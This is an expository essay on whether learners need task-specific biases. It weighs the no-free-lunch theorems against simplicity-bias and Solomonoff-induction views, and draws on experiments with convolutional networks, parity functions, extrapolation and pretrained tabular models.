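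Goldblum and colleagues also use the calculation to explain why years of testing on the same benchmarks have done little harm. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR and ImageNet in 2019, the ranking of the best models hardly changed. This explanation is only partial, because the bound assumes the list of models doesn't depend on the test set, but researchers often design new models in response to earlier scores. As with any hypothesis class, the list must also contain a good model.

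### Selection of learnable datasets

The datasets in these experiments may not represent the problems people face. If researchers tried to predict 1,000 things, found patterns in 50 and published only those datasets, every published dataset would be compressible even though 95% of the problems were not. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their observations may not hold for all datasets.

Defenders of this view could reply that selecting datasets does no harm if the selection follows people's interests, since it doesn't matter whether a learner fails on problems nobody wants to solve. But people do want to solve some problems that may have no learnable pattern, such as predicting next year's share prices. The objection about selection applies less to the experiment with tables. Those datasets may have become popular because some method could learn them, but probably nobody chose them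 because an image network could learn them.

Mingard and colleagues point out that their results can also be used in reverse, to identify the kind of data that networks can learn. They think the success of networks on many scientific problems reflects something deep about the structure of nature. But some of the same evidence would appear if researchers tended to choose or report problems that networks can learn. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to choose a set of problems before anyone knew which were learnable, then count both failures and successes.

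### The strength of a shared bias

A general preference for simplicity can rule out nearly all labellings and still leave too many, as it does with the parity functions. In the table of image networks, GoogLeNet and ViT-B/16 trained on the same CIFAR-100 images but differed in accuracy by 27 points. If both networks favour simple functions, as this view holds, the difference must come from more specific biases or from how well training worked.

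Mingard and colleagues address why large networks generalise at all, not what makes one network better than another. They expect other biases, including those that arise during training, to explain much of the recent progress in large language models. On this narrower view, a shared simplicity bias may explain why networks beat chance on so many kinds of data, but the accuracy that makes them useful on a particular task depends on something else.

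### Short descriptions that networks do not find

Data can also be simple in a way that a learner can't exploit. A cryptographic random-number generator can produce a million labels from a short program and a 128-bit key. The labels have very low Kolmogorov complexity, but no known practical learner can predict them better than chance. A more ordinary example is the parity of 31 bits. A single line of code can compute it, but an infinitely wide, fully connected network with a fixed kernel can hardly learn it from a million examples.

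Goldblum and colleagues concede that transformers have a similar limitation. Transformers perform a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they cannot run many short algorithms that would generalise well, and they fail on some simple problems with recursive structure.

Networks also don't always learn the simplest solution available. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) reports tests of ResNet-18 and other networks on data that a linear boundary could separate. The networks didn't always learn that boundary, so simplicity can't fully explain their bias. When a network does learn the simplest solution, that solution may be a shortcut that works only on data like the training set, a risk described in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*.

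The complexity of a function depends on the language used to describe it, so the claim that networks and data share a simplicity bias must specify a measure of simplicity. The experiments use several, including compressed file size, Lempel-Ziv complexity, formula length and the number of units in a network. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the measures they compared were correlated but differed in which regularities they detected, and left open which best captures those in real data. Ebtekar and colleagues add that narrow networks are closely related to short programs but not the same, and that nobody has yet established whether the bias of wide networks extends to all short programs.

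## The view that universal induction supplies the right bias

Goldblum and colleagues support a general preference for simplicity by pointing to its success on real data. Ebtekar and colleagues object that this reasoning is circular, because expecting a bias to keep working since it has worked before means generalising from past examples, which also requires a bias. Their alternative builds on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that gives some weight to every possible computer program. They claim only that no method within our reach can do much better, not that it will predict accurately.

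### Learning which bias to use

Suppose a learner faces N problems, each with n inputs and k possible labels, and sees the complete answer to each problem before starting the next. It could then adopt whichever bias would have worked best so far. Each problem has kⁿ possible answers, one for each function from inputs to labels. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that after m problems, k^((N−m)n) combinations of answers to the remaining problems are still possible, and that each function is the answer to the next problem in k^((N−m−1)n) of those combinations.

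To prove this, we number the functions and treat the whole series as one big function that maps each problem's position to the number of its answer. The learner has seen m values of this big function, so the earlier counting argument applies to the rest. For example, with two inputs and two labels, there are four functions. If the first two of four problems had the same answer, there are 16 possible combinations of answers to the last two, and each of the four functions is the answer to the third problem in four of them. The counts would be the same if a thousand earlier problems had all had that answer, with two still to come.

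Ebtekar and colleagues test whether evolution has already given us a good bias, using a toy model that reuses their arithmetic modulo 19. In an infinite population, each creature computes a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day the creatures receive a new input x, and only those that return x survive. If every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the creatures that were right on the first three days survives the fourth, the same proportion as on the first day.

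Selection works if the initial population is slightly uneven. Suppose one creature in a million computes f(x) = x and the rest are spread equally over all functions. These creatures make up 0.7% of the survivors after three days and 98% after six, so about 98% of the population survives the seventh day. Selection has amplified the initial bias. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution began with such a bias, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which makes functions with small circuits more common than others.

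### A mixture of predictors

Solomonoff induction uses the same arithmetic, with predictors in place of creatures. The data are a sequence of bits, and before each bit a predictor gives a probability to 0 and to 1. Its log loss on each bit is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. This is 1 bit for p = 0.5, 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. The total log loss of a predictor ν on a sequence x is log₂(1/ν(x)), where ν(x) is the product of the probabilities it gave to the bits of x.

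A mixture gives each predictor νᵢ a positive weight wᵢ, with a total of at most 1, and gives the whole sequence the probability

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

In effect, it averages the predictors' forecasts, and after each bit it shifts weight towards those that gave that bit a high probability.

A predictor's regret against another is its own loss minus the other's. Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes wᵢνᵢ(x), we have ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x), so the mixture's regret against νᵢ is at most log₂(1/wᵢ). This bound holds for every sequence, even one that an opponent chose to make the mixture fail.

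The table shows a mixture of three predictors on the sequence 10101010.

| Predictor | Initial weight | Loss after eight bits | Weight after eight bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 and 1 equal probability | ½ | 8.00 | 1.8% |
| Gives 1 a probability of 0.9 every time | ¼ | 13.90 | 0.01% |
| Gives 0.9 to the alternating pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, … | ¼ | 1.22 | 98.2% |
| Mixture of all three | – | 3.19 | – |

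The mixture's regret against the best predictor is 1.97 bits, just within the limit of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the pattern continued for a million bits, the limit would still be 2.

### A mixture of all programs

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed including every program in the mixture, and Leonid Levin later made the idea mathematically rigorous. We write a program by flipping a coin for each of its bits and run it on a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

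M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over programs p whose output begins with x.

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out of the sum, and shorter programs get more weight among those that remain. Some programs eventually stop printing, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1.

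M is also a mixture of predictors, because the first bits of a random program can specify a predictor and the remaining bits can supply any randomness it uses. A predictor that takes ℓ bits to specify has a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so the regret of M against it is at most about ℓ bits.

When a computable source generates the data, M's forecasts approach the true probabilities. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, cite Solomonoff's result that the expected squared errors sum to at most K ln 2 over the whole infinite sequence, where K is the length of the shortest program for the source. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 693, an average of less than 0.0007 per bit over the first million bits.

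All of this is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged equally over all 2ⁿ sequences of n bits, every predictor's log loss is at least n bits, and the loss of the predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability is exactly n. M's loss is much lower than n on sequences with short programs and slightly higher than n on most of the others.

### The argument from a structured world

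Earlier defenders of Solomonoff induction argued that its bias suits the real world. The no-free-lunch theorems assume that all observations are equally likely, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) rejects as absurd for any real situation. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) works out what follows for classification if simpler labellings are more likely.

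Lattimore and Hutter consider 2ⁿ inputs with two possible labels, and the learner sees all but k of the labels. If every labelling is equally likely, any learner gets half of the unseen labels wrong on average. If labellings have probabilities based on M, some learner does better than that once n is large enough. The proof relies only on the labelling in which every label is 1. This labelling has a short program, so its probability stays above some fixed positive level however many inputs there are, and a learner that has seen only 1s does better by predicting 1 for the unseen labels. They call the result "extremely weak", since the learner sees almost every label and the theorem guarantees only that its average loss is below one half.

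Their other, more useful theorem concerns a learner that returns the simplest labelling consistent with its sample. If the true labelling takes K bits to describe given the inputs, and the sample is m inputs drawn at random from a much larger set that is easy to describe, the loss is at most roughly 2K/m. For a 1,000-bit labelling and 100,000 examples, this bound is about 2%. The formula leaves out constants that Lattimore and Hutter estimate at around 100 to 500 bits each.

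The sample must also cover the inputs reasonably well. Suppose each of the 16 four-bit strings is labelled with its first bit, and the learner sees only the eight that start with 0. The simplest labelling that fits is probably 0 for every string, which is wrong on the other eight. A random sample would very probably avoid this.

Lattimore and Hutter accept that favouring simple problems is a bias, but call it universal because it doesn't favour one style of structured problem over another. This doesn't explain why future problems should be structured at all. If the reason is that past problems were structured, the theorem about learning to learn applies. Ebtekar and colleagues avoid the question by comparing the mixture with alternatives, without assuming anything about the data.

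### Information vantage points

The regret limit of ℓ bits is of little use when M is compared with a large model. A one-gigabyte language model has 8 billion bits, so on a sequence of a million bits the limit allows M to do far worse than the model, even though anyone who can download the model can run it with a short command.

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. Pointers to *Hamlet* include the full text, a compressed copy, a command that fetches the text from a website and, for someone who knows the play, the words "Text of Hamlet". The length of the shortest pointer depends on what one already has. The idea draws partly on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who argued that we should compare a method of induction only with other methods we could use.

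An information vantage point is a universal computer together with a reference tape q that holds everything already known. It is like a command line with internet access, where a short command can download a published dataset or model but not next year's share prices. The mixture M^q is defined like M, by running random programs, except that the programs can read q.

The theorem compares M^q with a rival predictor μ_p, where p is the rival's complete code, including any data stored in it. The information that p contains about a sequence x, beyond what is in q, is

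MI^q(p : x) = log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)).

This is the number of bits by which the mixture's loss on x would fall if p were added to the reference tape. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that for every rival and every sequence,

loss of M^q − loss of μ_p ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on the choice of universal computer.

The proof takes two steps. A computer that can read the rival's code p can run the rival, so the mixture with p on its reference tape includes the rival at a fixed weight. The mixture's loss is then at most a constant above the rival's. Removing p from the tape raises the mixture's loss by MI^q(p : x), by definition. If M^q has a loss of 600,000 bits on a sequence and the rival has a loss of 400,000, the rival's code must contain at least 200,000 bits of information about that sequence, minus the constant.

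The amount of information the code contains about the data can be much smaller than the code's length. If someone adds a billion random bits to a program, the limit based on length rises by a billion, but the limit based on information hardly changes, because those bits are unrelated to the data.

Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create such information. If a program of r bits uses q and random numbers to write a predictor, the predictor's expected information about x is at most r bits plus a constant. A program could guess 20 future coin flips correctly by luck, but only about once in a million attempts. If all physical processes are computable, these limits also apply to human engineers, who have to build predictors from what they know.

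### A guarantee about regret

The theorem doesn't show that M^q will have a low loss. On a sequence of coin flips, M^q loses about one bit per flip, and so does every rival without information about the flips. If a sequence follows a familiar pattern until tomorrow and then breaks it, M^q will probably predict the familiar pattern, and the theorem guarantees only that a rival can't do much better without information about the break. Ebtekar and colleagues say that we cannot be sure the world has any structure.

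They also prove a more conventional guarantee for data generated by a computable source. The expected loss of M^q exceeds the lowest that any predictor can achieve by at most the length of the shortest description of the source given q, up to a constant. They consider this guarantee weaker because what we know limits which rival predictors we could build, but not how complicated the source may be.

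A guarantee about regret can still help diagnose errors. Some image classifiers identify water birds by the water behind them. If M^q would make the same mistake from the same data, a better algorithm wouldn't help, and the designer would have to supply the missing information. Otherwise, a better algorithm could help. Since nobody can compute M^q, this is more a way of framing the question than a test.

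The guarantee also depends on how the mixture uses past data. A mixture that has been predicting a long run of 0s all along gives almost no probability to a 1 next. If it instead starts afresh with the run on its reference tape, the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed minimum, however long the run, because its regret is then measured against other predictors on the new data alone. Restarting for every problem gives a separate guarantee for each one, but multiplies the limit on total regret by the number of problems.

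### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can calculate M or M^q exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will never print anything more. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows that the difficulty extends beyond these mixtures. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents the argument as a conflict between requiring a universal predictor to eventually detect every computable pattern and requiring it to be computable.

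Suppose a predictor meets both conditions. We can build a sequence by running the predictor and choosing each bit to be one to which it gave a probability of at most one half, given the bits so far. The predictor then has a loss of at least one bit at every step. But this procedure computes the sequence, so a program that follows it predicts every bit with no loss. The predictor's regret against that program therefore grows without limit.

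Solomonoff's mixture partly avoids the problem. We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever an ℓ-bit program prints x. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates and can move up or down as they both rise, so we never know how accurate it is. Anyone using it must decide when to stop. Sterkenburg points out that if we use a computable rule to decide, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's argument defeats it. Without such a rule, we can't carry out the method. He concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

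Ebtekar and colleagues accept the mathematics and treat M^q as an ideal for unlimited computing time. One approximation gives each n-bit beginning of a program a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the available time. It competes with every rival that is both short and fast, but it can take around 10³⁰ times as long as a 100-bit rival. The theorem therefore identifies a best predictor for people with limited information but unlimited computing power. Real learners also have limited computing power, so a rival could beat an approximation of M^q by running faster, without having any extra information about the data.

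### Predictions of 0 or 1

The regret theorem covers only log loss, under which an uncertain predictor can limit its losses by giving both bits a probability near one half. The earlier no-free-lunch theorems count mistakes instead. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that if M^q has to name the next bit, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which it is always wrong. Over the first 1,000 bits of that sequence, M^q makes 1,000 mistakes, while either "always 0" or "always 1" makes at most 500, even though both rules contain almost no information about the data.

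They reply that nobody could produce this sequence without computing M^q, so it is unlikely to occur in nature. That is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about the data that the log-loss theorem didn't need. They suggest that a limit may exist for other kinds of loss, and leave it to future work.

Sterkenburg cites Gordon Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) in connection with this stricter setting, where success is easily shown to be rare. Once a predictor has made its last mistake, its own forecasts determine the rest of the sequence. Each finite beginning therefore leads to at most one sequence on which the predictor makes no further mistakes. There are countably many finite beginnings but uncountably many infinite sequences, so every predictor keeps making mistakes on almost all of them. However, there are only countably many computable sequences, and a predictor that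 isn't computable can eventually stop making mistakes on every one of them. This argument therefore counts against universal induction only if sequences that no program can produce matter.

### The choice of computer

Changing the universal computer changes the regret bounds by a constant, which doesn't matter for an infinite sequence but can for a finite one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of a computer whose shortest program is longer than 1,000 bits. The bound on the number of mistakes is then also above 1,000, so it doesn't rule out getting all of the first 1,000 predictions wrong.

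A lemma in the same paper makes it easy to build a strange universal mixture. If ν predicts 1 with certainty for the first 1,000 bits and 0 from then on, the mixture 0.999ν + 0.001M still gives positive weight to every program, and its loss never exceeds M's by more than 10 bits. But if the first 1,000 bits are all 1s, it gives at least a 99.9% probability that the next bit is 0.

This predictor would recover quickly if the next bit turned out to be 1, but an agent that chooses its own actions might not. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff induction with planning for reward. They construct a universal mixture under which departing from some fixed policy would very probably end all future reward. As long as the policy's expected reward is high enough, AIXI follows it and never gets the evidence that would correct this false prediction.

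Ebtekar and colleagues answer that the reference tape, q, removes most of the arbitrariness. If people have access to several programming languages, q can contain interpreters for all of them, and a program needs only a short pointer to choose one. The remaining constant depends on a basic computer that everyone could agree on, and Ebtekar and colleagues think we can choose one that makes the constant small.

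The reply works for languages people use, but it also makes the arrangement of q important. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. It is useless as a reference because directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book. A reference tape therefore favours whatever is easy to find on it, and so reflects what people have chosen to store and where. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe what we can use, but it is no evidence that what we have stored will suit the next problem.

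*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) combines this objection with the previous one. Defenders often answer that different computers lead to the same predictions in the long run, and that we can approximate a predictor we can't compute. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour, so they can't give both answers. Vantage points provide another answer to the problem of language, but the theorem is still about a predictor that can't be computed.

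### Universality without simplicity

Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs contributes to the guarantee. The proof of the regret limit requires only that every predictor in the mixture have a positive weight. We also get the same class of predictors if we replace the fair coins that generate programs with many other computable random sources, and under these sources short programs needn't be more probable. He thinks the theory shows that a good predictor includes all the possibilities, but finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds.

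He is right about the long run, but with finite data the weights matter a great deal. A predictor with a weight of 2^(−1,000,000) has almost no influence until the others have lost about a million more bits than it has. Since the weights add up to at most 1, most predictors must have tiny ones, and universality doesn't determine which. Ebtekar and colleagues partly agree, since they replace simplicity with accessibility. On their account, a short program should get more weight because we could easily have used it, whether or not short programs predict the world better.

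### Networks trained on random programs

Universal induction is useful in practice only if practical learners approximate it. One way to do this is to train a network on the outputs of random programs. A network that minimises log loss on sequences drawn from M gives each next bit the same probability as M does, provided it has unlimited data and capacity and training finds the best weights.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with programs in a minimal language of seven instructions. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. They trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on the programs' output, without giving them the programs. Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. Larger networks had lower regret, and all the networks had a lower log loss than a limit the researchers calculated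 from shortened versions of the programs.

In another test, the researchers trained networks on a simpler family of random sources, for which the best possible mixture is computable. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM, a type of recurrent network, matched it. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. Networks trained on random programs improved slightly on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings, that they hadn't trained on. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks reproduce the universality of Solomonoff induction.

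Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let a second network choose the programs. This generator writes them in a similar language, and a learner trains to predict their output. The researchers rewarded the generator for programs whose output would push the learner's weights along the direction in which they had recently been moving, or directly against it. Output that the learner has already mastered, or can't learn, hardly pushes the weights along that line. They couldn't reward the generator for unpredictable output alone, because random bytes are hard to predict and teach the learner nothing.

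They then tested the learner on text, code, images, music, speech and DNA without any further training. Its loss on these natural data fell steadily as they used more computing power for self-play. Except on DNA, it improved at a rate comparable to that of networks trained directly on such data. The learner could also pick up new tasks from examples in its input, and it reversed strings with almost 100% accuracy.

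In the same study, networks trained on programs drawn from a fixed distribution that favours short programs, as Solomonoff's does, improved much more slowly than networks trained by self-play. In 164 million such programs, the researchers found arithmetic sequences but no geometric, quadratic, cubic or Fibonacci sequences, all of which the self-play generator had found within 512 rounds. The fixed distribution gives every program some chance of being drawn, so this result suggests that including every program isn't enough in practice, and that much depends on which programs get the most weight. On text and code, networks trained on sentences from random grammars did better than the self-play networks, but they did worse on images, music and speech, which is the familiar trade-off between a specialised bias and a broad one.

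The experiments are small, with networks of fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues used some natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but not to train the weights. They stress that no amount of self-play can teach a network facts about a particular world, such as the words of a language.

Papers disagree about whether ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff induction, as the titles of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) show. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes itself as a first step towards understanding the gap between ideal and learned predictors, including those trained on a limited number of sequences.

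Ebtekar and colleagues think that leading AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, but call the evidence preliminary. They also apply the no-free-lunch theorem to the experiments with random programs. A network that fits every training sequence could still make any predictions on new ones, even if the training sequences came from Solomonoff's own distribution. The synthetic data therefore can't fully explain why these networks do well on new sequences. Their success must also depend on a bias that the architecture and training method had before any training, and nobody has yet established how close that bias is to universal.

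## Whether one learner does well across actual tasks

The three views are consistent with the same theorems but imply different results in practice. If a learner succeeds only by matching its data, a learner that suits one kind of problem should often do badly on another. If real data share a kind of simplicity, or if a mixture of all programs is the right starting point, a single learner could do well on most problems people have. The evidence is mixed. Changing one assumption can make a network need vastly more data, but a single pretrained model now beats separately tuned methods on most real tabular datasets.

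### Convolutional and fully connected networks

Convolutional networks usually classify images better than fully connected networks trained on the same images. A wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any convolutional network, with some weights set to zero and others made equal, so the difference isn't due to a lack of suitable functions. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) attributes it to how training selects among the functions a network can represent.

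The proof uses a symmetry of fully connected networks. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, which stays the same if we rotate or reflect the inputs and the weights together. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and stochastic gradient descent preserves the symmetry at every step. So if we rotate or reflect all the training and test inputs in the same way, the network makes the same predictions, apart from the randomness of its starting weights.

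For example, suppose each input has 1,000 coordinates, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1 and gives the label. After 500 random examples, about 61% of the coordinates have been zero in every example. Reversing the sign of one of these coordinates changes nothing in the training data, so the network must treat +1 and −1 there alike, even though their labels differ. It is therefore wrong half the time on inputs where one of these coordinates is nonzero, and its loss is at least 0.30. By contrast, a network that multiplies every coordinate by one shared weight and adds up the results needs only one example to learn the right sign for that weight.

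In the main theorem, the inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. A fully connected network needs at least on the order of d² examples, while a convolutional network needs a fixed number, whatever d is. The d² arises because the fully connected network has to learn every rotated version of the target equally well, and specifying one version takes d²/4 numbers. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and d²/4 is about 2.4 million.

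Li and colleagues tested a similar task, in which the label indicates whether an image's red channel has a larger sum of squares than its green channel. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected networks, even those with 10,000 units in each hidden layer, on both random images and CIFAR-10 photographs. The Adam optimiser doesn't preserve the full symmetry, but the network still treats all orderings of its inputs alike. For that case, Li and colleagues prove a gap between order d and a constant on a task that resembles classifying textures.

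If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the fully connected network would do as well as before, while a convolutional network would lose the neighbouring pixels it relies on. This advantage has no practical use, since nobody needs to classify shuffled photographs. The comparison favours the view that a bias has to fit the task, because a general preference for simple functions doesn't distinguish the two networks. The size of the gap is less informative, since the researchers built the task to produce it. It would count against this view if fully connected networks matched convolutional ones on ordinary photographs with the same training images. The success of convolutional networks on tables turned into images already counts against it to some extent, because it shows that a specialised bias can be useful on other kinds of data.

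### Parity functions

Parity functions have short programs, but kernel methods and gradient descent can hardly learn some of them. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Allen-Zhu and Li that gives a lower bound on the number of examples any kernel method needs to learn parities of k bits. With 30-bit inputs, there are 4,060 parities of three bits. The conservation law implies that after 400 examples, any fixed kernel has a learnability below 0.1 on at least one of them. Its mean squared error there is above 0.8, compared with 1 for ignoring the data. A learner that checks all 4,060 candidates finds the right one from 20 random examples more than 99% of the time. Rotation-invariant kernels do even worse on the parity of all the bits, as in the earlier example with 31 bits and a million examples.

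Gradient descent has a related problem. With squared error and labels of +1 and −1, the target affects the average gradient for a weight only through its overlap with one function, which measures how much the network's output at each input changes when the weight changes. There are about a billion parities on 30 bits, and the squares of their overlaps with any one function add up to that function's mean square, so a typical overlap is about 1/33,000 of the function's size. Sampling noise hides an overlap this small unless the learner uses around a billion examples, which is about the number of possible inputs. With fewer, the learner can tell almost nothing from the average gradient about which parity produced the labels.

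If the parity uses only three bits, the overlap can be as large as about 1/64, and a few thousand examples can be enough to detect it. This helps explain why Göring and colleagues' networks learned parities that depend on only a few of many bits. The calculation doesn't cover every way of using the examples, or the special architectures that can learn some parities.

These results only weakly support the view that a learner's bias has to fit the task, because practical data may contain nothing like a 30-bit parity. A standard network that learned random 30-bit parities from a few hundred examples would refute the calculation.

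### Harm from the simplicity bias

A preference for simple functions can hurt performance on more natural data. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Either half was enough to predict the label. The networks relied almost entirely on the digit, the simpler half, and their accuracy fell to about chance when the digit no longer matched the label.

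Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the bias by changing the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its weighted sum. The standard curve, ReLU, returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They instead defined the curve by about 50 movable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop moved the points to reduce the loss on held-out examples. Each round used new starting weights and a new data split, so that the curve would also work in later training runs.

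On four image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned activation functions hardly improved classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth curve much like the widely used GELU. Teney and colleagues then used the same images but trained the network to output the class number itself, such as 4 or 9 for a digit, instead of choosing among ten classes. Accuracy fell, and the learned functions now clearly helped.

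The researchers measured a network's complexity by adding up how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs. On the same images, more complex networks were more accurate when they had to output a number, but not when they had to choose a class, so the best degree of simplicity depended on the task. One likely reason is that a 4 and a 9 can look alike, but a network that outputs a number must give answers that differ by five.

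They also used 16 tabular datasets. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Networks with learned curves matched the trees, and sometimes beat them when each column had its own curve. On some datasets, however, the simplest networks did best and ReLU was nearly good enough.

These results favour a bias fitted to the task. If a single fixed curve had been best for images, numbers and tables, that would have supported a universal simplicity bias. But a learner that searches for a curve is still one learner, and it did well on all three kinds of problem. Complexity also doesn't fully explain accuracy, because on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, networks with different curves had different accuracies at the same level of complexity.

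### Predictions outside the training range

The no-free-lunch theorems concern inputs missing from the sample, and the problem is most visible when those inputs lie outside its range. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained learners on sin x for x between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. A polynomial of degree nine stays within about 0.007 of the sine over the training range, but at 3π the polynomial is about 796 and the sine is 0.

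The researchers gave some learners x itself and others the pair sin x and cos x. They also tested two pretrained models without changing their weights: TabPFN, which makes predictions for tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true values.

| Learner | Input | Error in the training range (%) | Error outside, if the sine continues (%) | Error outside, if the polynomial does (%) |
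|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | x | 0.3 | 155.9 | 100.6 |
| Neural network | sin x, cos x | 0.3 | 0.3 | 99.8 |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2 | 226.2 | 101.0 |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| TimesFM | x | – | 8.9 | 99.8 |

Both neural networks do equally well in the training range, but outside it their errors differ by a factor of about 520. The periodic inputs make the problem easy because they map every new x to a point already in the training data. They also contain the answer, so the success is unsurprising. If the polynomial had generated the data, the same inputs would have given an error of almost 100%.

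A noisy sample may not show which continuation is right. Suppose two candidate functions typically differ by 1% of the noise in the training range. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any method for choosing between them from 100 examples is right at most 52% of the time for at least one of the two. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 69%. In a separate test on the sine, cross-validation inside the training range chose the periodic inputs over polynomials and plain x in 81% of trials. Validation on points just beyond the range chose the periodic inputs in every trial.

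The researchers found similar failures in scientific data. They trained a network to predict the orbital periods of 1,881 planets close to their stars and tested it on 481 planets farther out, where its error rose from 6.9% to 79.0%. Linear regression on the logarithms of distance and stellar mass, the form Kepler's third law suggests, had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets. A network given the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9% because it didn't extend the linear relationship to greater distances.

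In another test, an image network learned to detect tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals. It ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one 99.8% of the time at those hospitals, but only 75.4% of the time at another hospital that stains its samples differently. Correcting for the stains raised the lower figure to 98.4%. Simply standardising the colours of each image raised it to 98.7%, so the useful assumption can be quite general.

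These results strongly favour the view that the user has to supply an assumption, at least when new data come from a different range from the training data. They are weaker evidence about the main dispute, which usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. They also count against the networks' bias more than against universal induction, since a mixture of programs would probably give "sin x" more weight than a polynomial with several exact coefficients. If a standard network correctly continued many different processes from plain inputs, that would be evidence for a shared bias, provided researchers had chosen the processes in advance.

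### Pretrained models for tables

Tables are a good test of whether one learner can do well across many different tasks, because bank records, patient histories and sensor readings have little in common on the surface. For about two decades, boosted trees tuned separately for each table were the strongest method. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux published "Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?"

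Pretrained models have since overtaken the trees. Such a model takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights. The current leader is the largest model described in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026). It has 214 million weights and was trained on about 138 million tables, all artificial.

A program generates each table from a random graph of causes and effects, with functions from eight families, such as small neural networks and tree ensembles. It then adds noise, correlated columns and missing values. It replaces any table on which a small tree ensemble can't reliably do better than predicting the average label. The training data therefore leave out most of the unpredictable targets, which carry most of the weight when the no-free-lunch theorems average over targets.

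*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the October leaderboards for two benchmarks, TabArena with 51 datasets and BeyondArena with 142. Both use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one in a head-to-head comparison. The two scales have different reference points, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Method | Training on each new table | TabArena | BeyondArena |
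|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular (largest) | None | 1,957 | 1,429 |
| LimiX-2 | None | 1,948 | 1,289 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | None | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | Tuned and combined | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | Tuned and combined | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Tuned and combined | 1,359 | 1,113 |

On TabArena, Kumo's 546-point lead over LightGBM implies that it wins about 96% of their comparisons. The differences in error are smaller, since switching to the best method for each dataset would reduce error by an average of 4.4% from Kumo's level and 17.1% from LightGBM's. Kumo also ranks first on six other benchmarks, including one of biomedical tables with a median of nearly 13,000 columns, although the tables it was trained on had at most 100.

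This is the best evidence so far that real problems share a structure that one learner can exploit. The model was not trained on any real tables, yet it beats methods that people tuned for each dataset. The result is weaker evidence for universal induction, because the generator that produced the training data is a hand-built mixture of functions rather than a mixture of all programs.

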